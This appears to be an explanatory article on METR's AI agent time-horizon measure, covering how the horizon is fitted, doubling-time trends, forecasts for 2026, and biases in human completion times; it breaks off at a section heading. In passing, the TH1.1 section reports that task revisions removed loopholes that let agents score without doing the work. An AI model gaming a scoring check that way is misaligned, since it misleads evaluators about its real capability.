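# External validity of AI agent benchmarks: checking capability trends against older data, human completion times, repository maintainers and uncontaminated tasks

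## What a time horizon measures and why it may not carry over to real work

An AI agent is a language model together with a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands, edit files and continue over many steps. Researchers measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. Since 2025, a measure called the time horizon has become central to forecasts of AI progress. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure, which is based on how long the tasks an agent can do would take a person. The horizons of the best models have grown exponentially since 2019, and forecasters extend that trend to estimate when agents will be able to do tasks that take a person weeks or months.

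Such forecasts depend on the benchmark's external validity, which is the degree to which its results also hold for other tasks, people and settings. Suppose an applicant copies a printed page at 80 words a minute in a typing test. If the same person types at about 80 words a minute on the job, the test has high external validity. If interruptions, corrections and the need to think of what to write reduce the speed to 40, it has less. But if office typing is always half as fast as test typing, an applicant who doubles the test score also doubles the office speed, so the test gives the right rate of improvement even though it gives the wrong level. Time horizons can also be right about one and wrong about the other, and most forecasts rely on the rate.

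### From tasks to a trend line

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans take to complete tasks that the model is estimated to complete half the time. Their procedure starts with 170 tasks from three suites.

HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 of the 170 tasks, in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They take people between 1 minute and 30 hours. A one-minute task requires a simple fact from Wikipedia. A 56-minute task requires a Python script that converts data from one format to another, using rules the agent must work out from example files. RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, each eight hours long. In one, the agent is given a language model with part of it scrambled and must recover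 as much of its performance as possible. The remaining 66 tasks are Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps of 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files most likely contains a password. METR wrote SWAA because the shortest HCAST tasks take about a minute, and a model as early as GPT-3 fails all of those.

METR paid baseliners, professionals with about five years' experience on average, to do timed HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, while its own staff did the SWAA tasks. The paper draws on more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, except that RE-Bench tasks count as eight hours by design and researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks themselves.

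Each agent then attempts the same tasks, about eight times per task. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks with graded scores, METR set a pass mark to represent human performance. This gives each model a success rate on every task, to compare with the time humans took.

To those points METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 on very short tasks towards 0 on very long ones:

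p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the human time for the task. The fit gives each model a 50% horizon, h, and a steepness, β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p is σ(0), which is one half. The steepness β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6 per doubling of task length (that is, with logarithms to base 2). The curve then gives these chances:

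| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 60 minutes | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

The 80% row comes from solving the equation for task length. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the task must be about a fifth as long as the 60-minute horizon, or 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in their data, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at the horizon, so a model with a one-hour horizon still has a one-in-seven chance of completing a full day's task (bottom row).

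The curve used to estimate time horizons assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty, whether from 3 minutes to 6 or from 3 hours to 6. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

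The other feature is that results at one end of the curve affect its shape at the other. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and these failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, which stretches it at the long end. When METR (2026) changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The effect was large for this model because it was near the upper limit of the suite, where few tasks constrain the curve.

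As the last step, Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend by regressing the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon on the model's release date. A straight line on that scale means that the horizon grows by a constant factor per unit of time, and the slope gives the doubling time. The models ranged from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), with a horizon of 2 seconds, to its o3 (2025), with a horizon of about 110 minutes. The doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, calculated by refitting the trend 10,000 times on random resamples of the tasks and runs. Press accounts sometimes misreport the doubling time. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original plot's doubling time as four months.

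Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's time horizon. If a suite contains tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon rises together and the slope stays roughly the same.

The forecast also depends mostly on the slope. Kwa and colleagues' example starts from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, and uses a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, a horizon of one working month (167 hours) is eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If o1's true horizon on real work were half as long, the date would slip by 0.6 years, and if it were a tenth as long, by about two years. If the true doubling time were twice as long, the date would slip by 4.8 years. Evidence that agents do worse on real tasks than on the benchmark therefore weakens the forecast less than evidence that they improve more slowly on real tasks.

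In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) brought METR's measurements up to November 2026, using a suite that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

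### What the number does not mean

A time horizon measures how hard the tasks are that an AI agent can complete, based on how long they take people, though many readers take it for the length of time the agent can work alone. An agent with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, and it may need only a fraction of that time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with METR's current measurements, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in part because they often write code in a single pass and have less to look up. An agent that runs for days on a long list of small jobs does not necessarily have a horizon of days. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

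A model can succeed at tasks longer than its horizon. With a horizon of 110 minutes, o3 succeeded at several tasks of more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* wrongly describes the horizon as the longest task a model can manage, although it then gives the correct procedure.

At a 50% time horizon, a model solves some tasks every time, fails others every time, and solves the rest only on some runs. METR looked at GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. The agent passed about a third of them on every run, failed about a third on every run, and was inconsistent on the rest. Someone who hands such tasks to an agent can therefore expect rerunning it to help only with the last third.

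In January 2026 METR published a note by one of the paper's main authors on conclusions that the evidence does not support. One is that the horizon estimates are precise. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was then estimated at 4 hours and 49 minutes, but the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and the author could not tell whether the true value was nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5. With this much uncertainty, it makes little sense to rank two models whose horizons differ by 10%.

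A horizon also applies only to a particular field of work, so a statement such as "AI has a five-hour horizon" is incomplete unless it names the tasks. METR's follow-up measurements gave fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require the agent to operate a computer by looking at the screen, where poor perception is one of the obstacles.

According to the note, a time horizon is also not a rule for which tasks to delegate. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, particularly when the result is hard to check, and a 50% horizon gives little guidance about which tasks an agent can do that reliably. Measuring a 99% horizon directly would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, almost none of them faulty. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work automated, because an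 agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

The author still defends the long-run slope, one doubling every six to seven months, as a measure of progress on software and research tasks. This claim is about tasks like those in the suite, so extending it to paid work in general requires a further argument.

### How the tasks differ from real work

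Kwa and colleagues name several systematic differences between their tasks and the work that people are paid to do:

- A program scores every task. Solutions have to come in a form that the program can check, which leaves less room for open-ended problems and for judgment about what is worth doing.
- No other agents take part, human or artificial. Nobody has to coordinate with a colleague or outguess a competitor.
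- The surroundings stay still. Files and systems seldom change unless the agent changes them, whereas a live product changes all the time.
- Single mistakes rarely cost much. METR avoided punishing tasks partly to hold down the expense of timing people on them.
- Few tasks require the agent to make do with a scarce resource, such as a limited number of queries.
- The tasks need little context, meaning knowledge that insiders have and the task description does not give.

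How long a task takes depends on how well the person doing it knows the code. A repository's maintainer, who looks after the code and decides which changes to merge, remembers earlier bugs, knows where things are, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. A contractor seeing the code for the first time knows none of this and takes longer. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. An experienced insider may need much less time for the same task, so a horizon measured in insiders' hours would be correspondingly shorter.

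Differences like these certainly cast doubt on whether the level of a time horizon carries over to real work. It is less clear whether the trend carries over, and the strongest reason for doubt is automatic scoring. Laboratories train models with reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt a problem many times and strengthens whatever earned a good score. A program that can grade a benchmark task can also supply the score in training. According to METR's January note, a benchmark author who wants gradable tasks that do not overstate the models' ability at all would have to build more realistic tasks than the laboratories build for training, which is hard. Reinforcement learning is more difficult to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. If progress comes mainly from training on checkable problems, horizons on those problems could keep doubling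 at the same rate while ability at other work grows more slowly.

This argument describes a mechanism but does not show how large its effect is. Some of the skills behind longer horizons, such as recovering from mistakes and using tools properly, should also help with untidy work. Only measurements outside the original suite can show how much they help there.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from large open-source projects such as django and matplotlib. Its makers filtered the issues for clear descriptions and for solutions that automatic tests can check. Each issue has a time annotation, an estimate of how long it would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code.

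Kwa and colleagues repeated their method on that benchmark and compared the trend among recent models with the horizons of older ones. They also scored their own tasks for messiness, to see whether agents were also improving on the messier ones. In another check, they gave agents issues from one of METR's internal repositories and timed both maintainers and contractors on them. Later researchers have re-examined the human completion times, asked maintainers whether they would merge patches that pass the tests, and looked for benchmark tasks and solutions in the models' training data.

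## Checking the trend against older models and against later ones

A straight line usually fits the points used to draw it, so the seven-month doubling time needs to be tested on models that weren't used to estimate it. Kwa and colleagues used retrodiction, fitting a trend to recent models and checking whether it gave the right time horizons for older ones. The trend can also be tested forward on models released since spring 2025, whose horizons have grown faster than it implied.

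### From GPT-4 back to GPT-2

Kwa and colleagues first measured nine models from 2023 and 2024, using only HCAST and RE-Bench, and found that the horizon doubled about every six months. The error bars were very wide because only two of the models, both versions of GPT-4, dated from 2023 and the whole series covered five doublings. On the 2024 models alone, the doubling time was about three months. Over five years, a six-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about a thousand and a three-month doubling time by about a million, so these data could not support a forecast.

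To extend the series to models from before GPT-4, METR built SWAA, a set of 66 questions in five families. In three families, the person or model chooses from a list of files, teams that could investigate an alert, or responses to a request. In the other two, they fill in a missing word of code or do simple arithmetic. Staff set the human times using a purpose-built web page that timed them only while they read the question and chose an answer. METR's usual setup for timing contractors adds seconds or tens of seconds, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds.

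With SWAA, METR could measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Kwa and colleagues fitted one trend line to all models since 2019, on all tasks, and another to models from 2023 to 2025, without SWAA. The first had a doubling time of 207 days and the second had one of 172 days. They extended the second line back to 2019 and judged the difference between the two to be within the margin of error.

A rough calculation, which is not Kwa and colleagues' own, shows how close the agreement is. OpenAI released o3, with its horizon of 110 minutes, in April 2025, which is 2,253 days after GPT-2 came out in February 2019. Dividing 2,253 by the doubling time gives the number of doublings in between. Halving 110 minutes that many times gives the horizon GPT-2 should have had:

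| Doubling time | Doublings between GPT-2 and o3 | Implied horizon of GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 24.8 | 0.0002 seconds |
| 172 days | 13.1 | 0.75 seconds |
| 207 days | 10.9 | 3.5 seconds |
| 12 months | 6.2 | 90 seconds |

The measured value is 2 seconds. All the figures in the last column are somewhat too high because o3 lies above the fitted trend. Starting from a point on the line instead would move the 207-day figure closer to 2 seconds and the 172-day figure further from it.

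The prediction from a 172-day doubling time is off by a factor of less than three, over a period in which the horizon grew more than 3,000-fold, while a three-month doubling time gives an error of several thousand-fold. So whatever the growth rate was in 2024, the horizon cannot have doubled every three months since 2019, or only once a year. The check could easily have failed, and it considerably narrowed the range of plausible long-run rates.

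### How much three old models can show

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are the only models in the series from before 2023, and nearly all the information about them comes from SWAA, where they scored 40%, 65% and 95%. On HCAST, GPT-3 scored zero and GPT-3.5 scored 1%. METR did not run GPT-2 on the longer tasks, because it cannot take in enough text at once to work with METR's scaffold, and entered zeros for it instead. Given GPT-3's score, this is a safe assumption, and Kwa and colleagues found that leaving the zeros out made almost no difference. Because the early models' results depend so heavily on SWAA, the early part of the trend measures how well models answer short questions, while the later part measures how well they work through many steps with tools.

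GPT-3.5's time horizon is particularly hard to estimate. METR aimed SWAA at questions that take people 2 to 15 seconds, while most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes. A model that passes 95% of SWAA and 1% of HCAST has a horizon somewhere between those ranges, and the estimate depends largely on the assumed shape of the logistic curve. Human completion times were also measured differently for the two sets. On HCAST tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, whereas SWAA times excluded the general instructions.

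Guessing is another problem, because a model that knows nothing would still get about a quarter of the SWAA questions that offer four answers right. The horizon formula doesn't correct for this. Kwa and colleagues say that guessing affects only GPT-2 and GPT-3 and does not meaningfully change their results, but those are two of the three models that the retrodiction depends on. If every question had four options, a score of 40% would mean that GPT-2 knew the answer to 20% and guessed the rest. Correcting for guesses would shorten GPT-2's horizon, which would make the long-run trend steeper and bring it closer to the 172-day line, strengthening the agreement that Kwa and colleagues report.

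Errors of this size change the estimated doubling time only modestly, because nearly 12 doublings separate GPT-2 from o3. The doubling time calculated from those two models alone is 193 days. It would be 178 days if GPT-2's true horizon were 1 second, and 211 days if it were 4 seconds.

METR already had the later trend when it built SWAA, so it could have chosen questions that put the old models on the line. Its procedure makes such tuning, deliberate or unconscious, unlikely. METR wrote 71 questions without running any model on them, dropped only the five that more than one person had failed, and developed the prompt on a separate set of questions. Writing the questions blind does not resolve the gap in task lengths or the problem of the two clocks.

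The phrase "within the margin of error" deserves less weight because the two estimates would have to differ greatly before anyone could call them inconsistent. The 207-day estimate has a 95% interval more than two months wide, and the estimate from recent models alone is even less certain. Both estimates also include every model from 2023 onwards, which makes them more similar. The 172-day line includes o3, which came out after METR had first published the long-run trend, so it was not a prediction fixed in advance. The retrodiction is good at ruling out large changes of pace, but it could easily miss a moderate one.

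### New tasks and a faster trend since 2023

In January 2026 METR released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the suite to 228 tasks. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, or loopholes that let an agent score without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models, none of them from before 2023. It therefore made a hybrid series for the long-run trend, combining the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new values for later models.

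| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (hybrid series) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The match in the top row is less reassuring than it looks, because both series share their three earliest points. The rows below it changed because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for which tasks to include. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but this had little effect. On the new suite, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

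The 131-day estimate falls inside the original suite's 95% interval for the same period (129 to 211 days). But that interval allows for drawing an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks. Revising only part of the suite changed the estimate by a fifth, which shows how much it depends on the choice of tasks.

The retrodiction fails at the new rate. TH1.1 gives o3 a horizon of 121 minutes. Extrapolating back from o3 to February 2019 at 131 days per doubling gives GPT-2 a horizon of 0.05 seconds, 40 times shorter than the measured one. Even at 161 days, the slow end of METR's interval, the result is 0.45 seconds. The simplest explanation is that horizons grew more slowly before GPT-4 than after it. They doubled about every 220 days between GPT-2 and the first version of GPT-4, which has a horizon of 3.5 minutes on TH1.1.

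This bend in the trend depends heavily on GPT-4. Lowering GPT-4's horizon makes growth look slower before 2023 and faster afterwards. Its horizon lies between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where, as the previous section described, longer tasks are barely harder for AI systems. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for this, their estimates for some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fell outside METR's 95% intervals. Errors in the human completion times are a less likely cause of the bend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how those times enter the calculation and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

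Evidence of a speed-up also comes from outside METR's suite. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports acceleration on three measures of AI capability, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a benchmark where models have no external tools, but the benchmark has only about one year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little for a firm conclusion. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose results a program cannot easily check.

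People who accepted the speed-up disagreed about whether it would last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the new pace at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old seven-month doubling time. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing spending and could no longer expand so quickly.

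### Forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, published predictions for the year on January 14, 2026. The longest time horizon measured for any model at that point was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours in case the faster recent trend was real, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

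By early March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours. Even if growth then fell back to one doubling every seven months, the horizon would pass 30 hours by December. Cotra gave the 12-hour estimate less weight than the individual task results because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

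Such forecasts soon became impossible to score on the suite they were made for. The tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). TH1.1 has more long tasks, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. On May 8, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a model passes nearly every task in a suite, there are no harder tasks to show whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200.

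METR responded with TH2, a suite of much longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues used it for their November 2026 results and also tried tasks that call for judgment, on which models do worse. Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is equivalent to tenfold growth a year. This rate lies between the TH1.1 rates for models since 2023 and since 2024, so the slowdown that the LessWrong post expected had not appeared by then.

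The next table compares these measurements with what two constant rates would have predicted, starting in both cases from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025:

| Date | At 207 days per doubling | At 131 days per doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 3.9 hours | 5.9 hours | 5.3 hours |
| February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 4.9 hours | 8.7 hours | 12 hours |
| November 2026 (best models on TH2) | 13 hours | 40 hours | about a work week |

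The long-run rate predicted Opus 4.5's horizon tolerably well, given that the model's interval on TH1.1 runs from 2.8 to 12.2 hours. By November 2026 its prediction was too low by a factor of about three, even though the projection started from a model above the trend. At 207 days per doubling, the horizon would have reached 40 hours in October 2027, eleven months later than it did. The 131-day rate was far more accurate. METR used Opus 4.5, the first row, to estimate this rate, so only the other two rows test its predictions.

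The work-week figure in the last row needs some caution because it is a round number from press reports and comes from a different suite. A partial revision could change the doubling time by a fifth, so a new set of much longer tasks could change both the level and the rate by more. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate per doubling of human time beyond the current range. If 40-hour tasks are only slightly harder for an agent than 20-hour tasks, horizons will grow quickly in that range even if the models improve no faster.

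Taken at face value, a work week in November is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and well below the March guess of more than 100 hours. Cotra relied too much on the long-run trend in January and may have relied too much on one noisy measurement in March. However, the March guess was about tasks like those in the older suite, and no one has a reliable measurement of them.

Cotra also doubts that the unit still makes sense at this length. Several people cannot usefully share the work of fixing one failing test, because each step depends on the one before, but a team can write a design document for a month-long project and divide the work. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, an agent that reliably does 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, and the horizon would stop being informative. Cotra expects that long projects can be only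 partly divided this way, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

### Which curve the data support

The retrodiction and the forward test both compare the data with straight lines on a logarithmic scale. In a 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, Jonas Moss argued that several trajectories fit about equally well, including some in which the growth rate increases. If so, a good fit to one curve is weak evidence for its forecast, because curves that nearly match over the observed years can diverge quickly afterwards.

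Kwa and colleagues compared three curves and found that an exponential explained at least 96% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon, while a linear and a hyperbolic curve fitted poorly. They didn't try more flexible curves because, with only 12 frontier models, these would probably fit noise. That is a sensible reason to prefer the simple curve, but it isn't evidence against the others. A double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows, includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it can always fit at least as well. An S-shaped curve also looks exponential before it starts to level off. METR rejects the S-shaped curve for forecasting because it sees no sign of a slowdown and because small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings, but a ceiling could still exist.

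Nguyen and Fithian found support for steady growth without converting task difficulty into human time. They estimated each model's ability on an abstract scale and plotted it against release date. After rescaling, the points were almost identical to METR's time horizons. The smooth rise therefore seems to be a real feature of how models perform on these tasks, even if "minutes of human work" is not quite the right label for the axis. The agreement covers only the models and tasks already measured, so it provides little evidence about which curve later models will follow.

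The fit gives little help in choosing a curve, so the choice depends on what one believes drives the growth. Kwa and colleagues give reasons to expect either slower or faster growth. Training models to act over many steps may explain the faster growth since 2024, and it could continue or turn out to be a one-time gain. The computing power used to train the leading models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and 2025, and may not be able to grow by several more orders of magnitude in five years. AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress. A system able to do any task an expert can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so the curve would have to become steeper than an exponential before such a system existed.

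The choice of doubling time makes a large practical difference. Starting from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in July 2027, while a doubling time of 207 days gives the same horizon in January 2028. The horizon reaches a working year (2,000 hours) in mid-2028 at the faster rate and in early 2030 at the slower one. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for one working month was mid-2029, though they noted that the 2024–2025 trend would bring it forward to 2027 or even late 2026.

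Backtesting is a more formal way to choose between forecasting methods. The forecaster hides the most recent results, has each method predict them from the earlier ones, and keeps the method with the smallest errors. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six methods on 38 language models. It then used a two-step method that predicts a model's rating in head-to-head comparisons from its release date, and then predicts its benchmark score from that rating. The forecast was that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was slightly too high, although the paper had warned that it might be too conservative. A backtest favors the method that would have worked in the past, and a forecaster who had backtested METR's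 series in early 2025 would have had only a handful of models from after the apparent change of pace.

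## How human completion times are measured and how much their errors matter

Time horizons are expressed in hours of human work, so errors in timing people change how capable the models appear. The times come from a handful of contractors per task, and one may take several times as long as another to complete the same task. A forecast can still be accurate despite large timing errors if they are the same for short and long tasks, but errors that grow or shrink with task length are much more likely to distort it.

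### How METR times a task

METR says most of its baseliners attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR records their screens and audio so that reviewers can catch cheating, and it pays bonuses for completing a task and for finishing faster than other baseliners.

Kwa and colleagues began with about 460 attempts on HCAST and kept 286, after removing failures and attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. They took the geometric mean of the remaining times, which limits the influence of a few very slow attempts and predicts the models' success better than the ordinary average does. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half.

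For the 21 HCAST tasks without a successful timed attempt, researchers based their estimates on similar tasks and on trial runs that staff had done under looser conditions. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in the larger suite, TH1.1, have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Such estimates can be badly wrong. One HCAST contributor wrote a task with an easy and a hard version, and METR's data give 18 hours for the easy one and 10 for the hard one (*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*).

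The estimates are hard to replace with measurements because long tasks take people so many hours. Four attempts at each of twenty 40-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than the 2,529 hours spent on all the timed attempts in the original paper.

RE-Bench reverses the procedure by fixing the time and measuring the score. Baseliners had eight hours to do as well as they could, and the average score of those who spent seven to nine hours became the pass mark. Baseliners could use AI tools, so the pass mark may be higher than people could reach without them, which would make the models look worse on these tasks.

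### Why the recorded times are biased

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out failed attempts. They had too few attempts per task to work out how the chance of finishing rises with the time spent. Many people also failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, an interruption or the wrong expertise.

The people who succeed tend to be the fast ones, so dropping the failures makes tasks look shorter than they are. The HCAST contributor's *Notes* illustrate this with two imaginary tasks, one equally likely to take any time from 1 to 10 hours and the other any time from 1 to 100 hours. Both would get about the same recorded length. Suppose everyone stops after eight hours, the most that METR paid for. The successful times for both tasks are then spread evenly between one and eight hours, with a geometric mean of 4 hours. Without the limit, the geometric means would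 be 4.8 hours and 39 hours. The recorded length does not reflect that 22% of people fail the first task and 93% fail the second.

The bias is largest for long tasks, where the success rate is often below 50%. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that their long tasks take people longer than recorded. If so, they underestimate the models' abilities and perhaps also the pace of improvement.

METR's payment scheme made the problem worse. Contractors who doubted they would succeed at a task could earn more by guessing quickly or by giving up and moving on to an easier one. This probably eliminated more of the slow attempts that would have succeeded on long tasks than on short ones.

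On short tasks, the main bias instead makes recorded times too long, because reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer take up much of the time. If a 10-minute task includes five minutes of this, the recorded time is twice the working time. The same five minutes would add only 2% to a four-hour task. In the 50 recordings that METR staff reviewed, baseliners also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to set up port forwarding. If that share is similar for short and long tasks, this relearning lengthens all of them by about the same factor.

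ErnestScribbler also suggests that stronger baseliners may have worked on the harder tasks. The recorded times for hard tasks would then come from faster people than the times for easy tasks, and long tasks would again look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

### The baseliners' own time horizon

Fitting the same logistic curve to people's successes and failures gives a time horizon for them too. METR's baseliners had a horizon of about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues had expected around eight hours, because METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task.

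They consider this figure artificially low, because many of the failures seemed to result from the payment scheme. Someone who gives up on a four-hour task after 20 minutes counts as having failed it, although the attempt is little evidence of what that person could do in four hours. The way METR sets task lengths lowers the figure further. If most people would need 15 hours for a task but the few who finished took four, METR counts it as a four-hour task, and all the failures count as failures at that length.

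In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 110 minutes, already longer than the human contractors' 90 minutes. This doesn't show that o3 was better than the contractors at software work, since they may have abandoned some tasks out of boredom or for better-paid work.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* nevertheless defines a model's horizon as the task length at which its success curve crosses that of the human baseliners. On shorter tasks, the model is more reliable than people. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period, and the post concludes that models would reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027.

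The faster growth may come from the definition. Write h and β for the horizon and steepness of a model's curve, and H and B for those of the human curve. Setting the two curves equal gives the crossing point, t:

log t = (β log h − B log H) / (β − B)

If the human curve is shallower than the model's, each doubling of the ordinary horizon h more than doubles the crossing point t, multiplying it by 2 to the power β/(β − B). If the human curve is 72% as steep as the model's, the exponent is about 3.6, so the crossing point doubles about 3.6 times as often as the ordinary horizon. This matches the ratio between the doubling times of 6.8 and 1.9 months. A modest difference in steepness could therefore produce the whole speed-up even if the models improved no faster than METR's trend implies. The steepness of the human curve also depends on the failures that METR has good reason to distrust.

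### Constant errors and errors that vary with length

Take three imaginary models, released a year apart, with true horizons of 15 minutes, one hour and four hours. Their horizon doubles every six months. The table shows what happens to the measured horizons if the human times are wrong in different ways:

| Error in the human times | First model | Second model | Third model | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
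| None | 15 min | 60 min | 240 min | 6 months |
| All times twice as long | 30 min | 120 min | 480 min | 6 months |
| Five minutes of reading added to every task | 20 min | 65 min | 245 min | 6.6 months |
| Times 25% too short at one hour, 44% at four hours | 15 min | 45 min | 135 min | 7.6 months |
| Times 25% too long at one hour, 56% at four hours | 15 min | 75 min | 375 min | 5.2 months |

Doubling all the times doubles every horizon, but each model's horizon is still four times as long as the previous model's. On a logarithmic scale, the line moves up and its slope stays the same. In the last three rows, the error changes the ratio between the times for short and long tasks, so the growth rate changes too.

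More generally, suppose a task of true length t has a recorded length of c × t^γ. The logarithm of the recorded length is then log c + γ log t. The constant c moves the trend line up or down, while γ multiplies its slope and so divides the doubling time. In the fourth row γ is 0.79, so a doubling time of six months becomes 6 / 0.79 = 7.6 months.

Dropping failures, giving the hardest tasks to the strongest people and counting the time spent on instructions all make γ smaller than 1. If these were the only errors, the true horizon would be growing faster than METR's trend. Slow contractors raise c without changing the trend, as long as they are slow by the same factor on every task.

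A length-dependent error also matters less when the trend covers more doublings. GPT-2 and o3 are so many doublings apart that one more or one fewer changes the doubling time by less than 10%. Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, released 295 days later, the horizon on TH1.1 doubled only 2.6 times, or once every 115 days. One more doubling would reduce the doubling time to 83 days, and one fewer would raise it to 188. The recent acceleration is therefore much more sensitive to timing errors than the long-run trend.

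### What happens when the times are treated as uncertain

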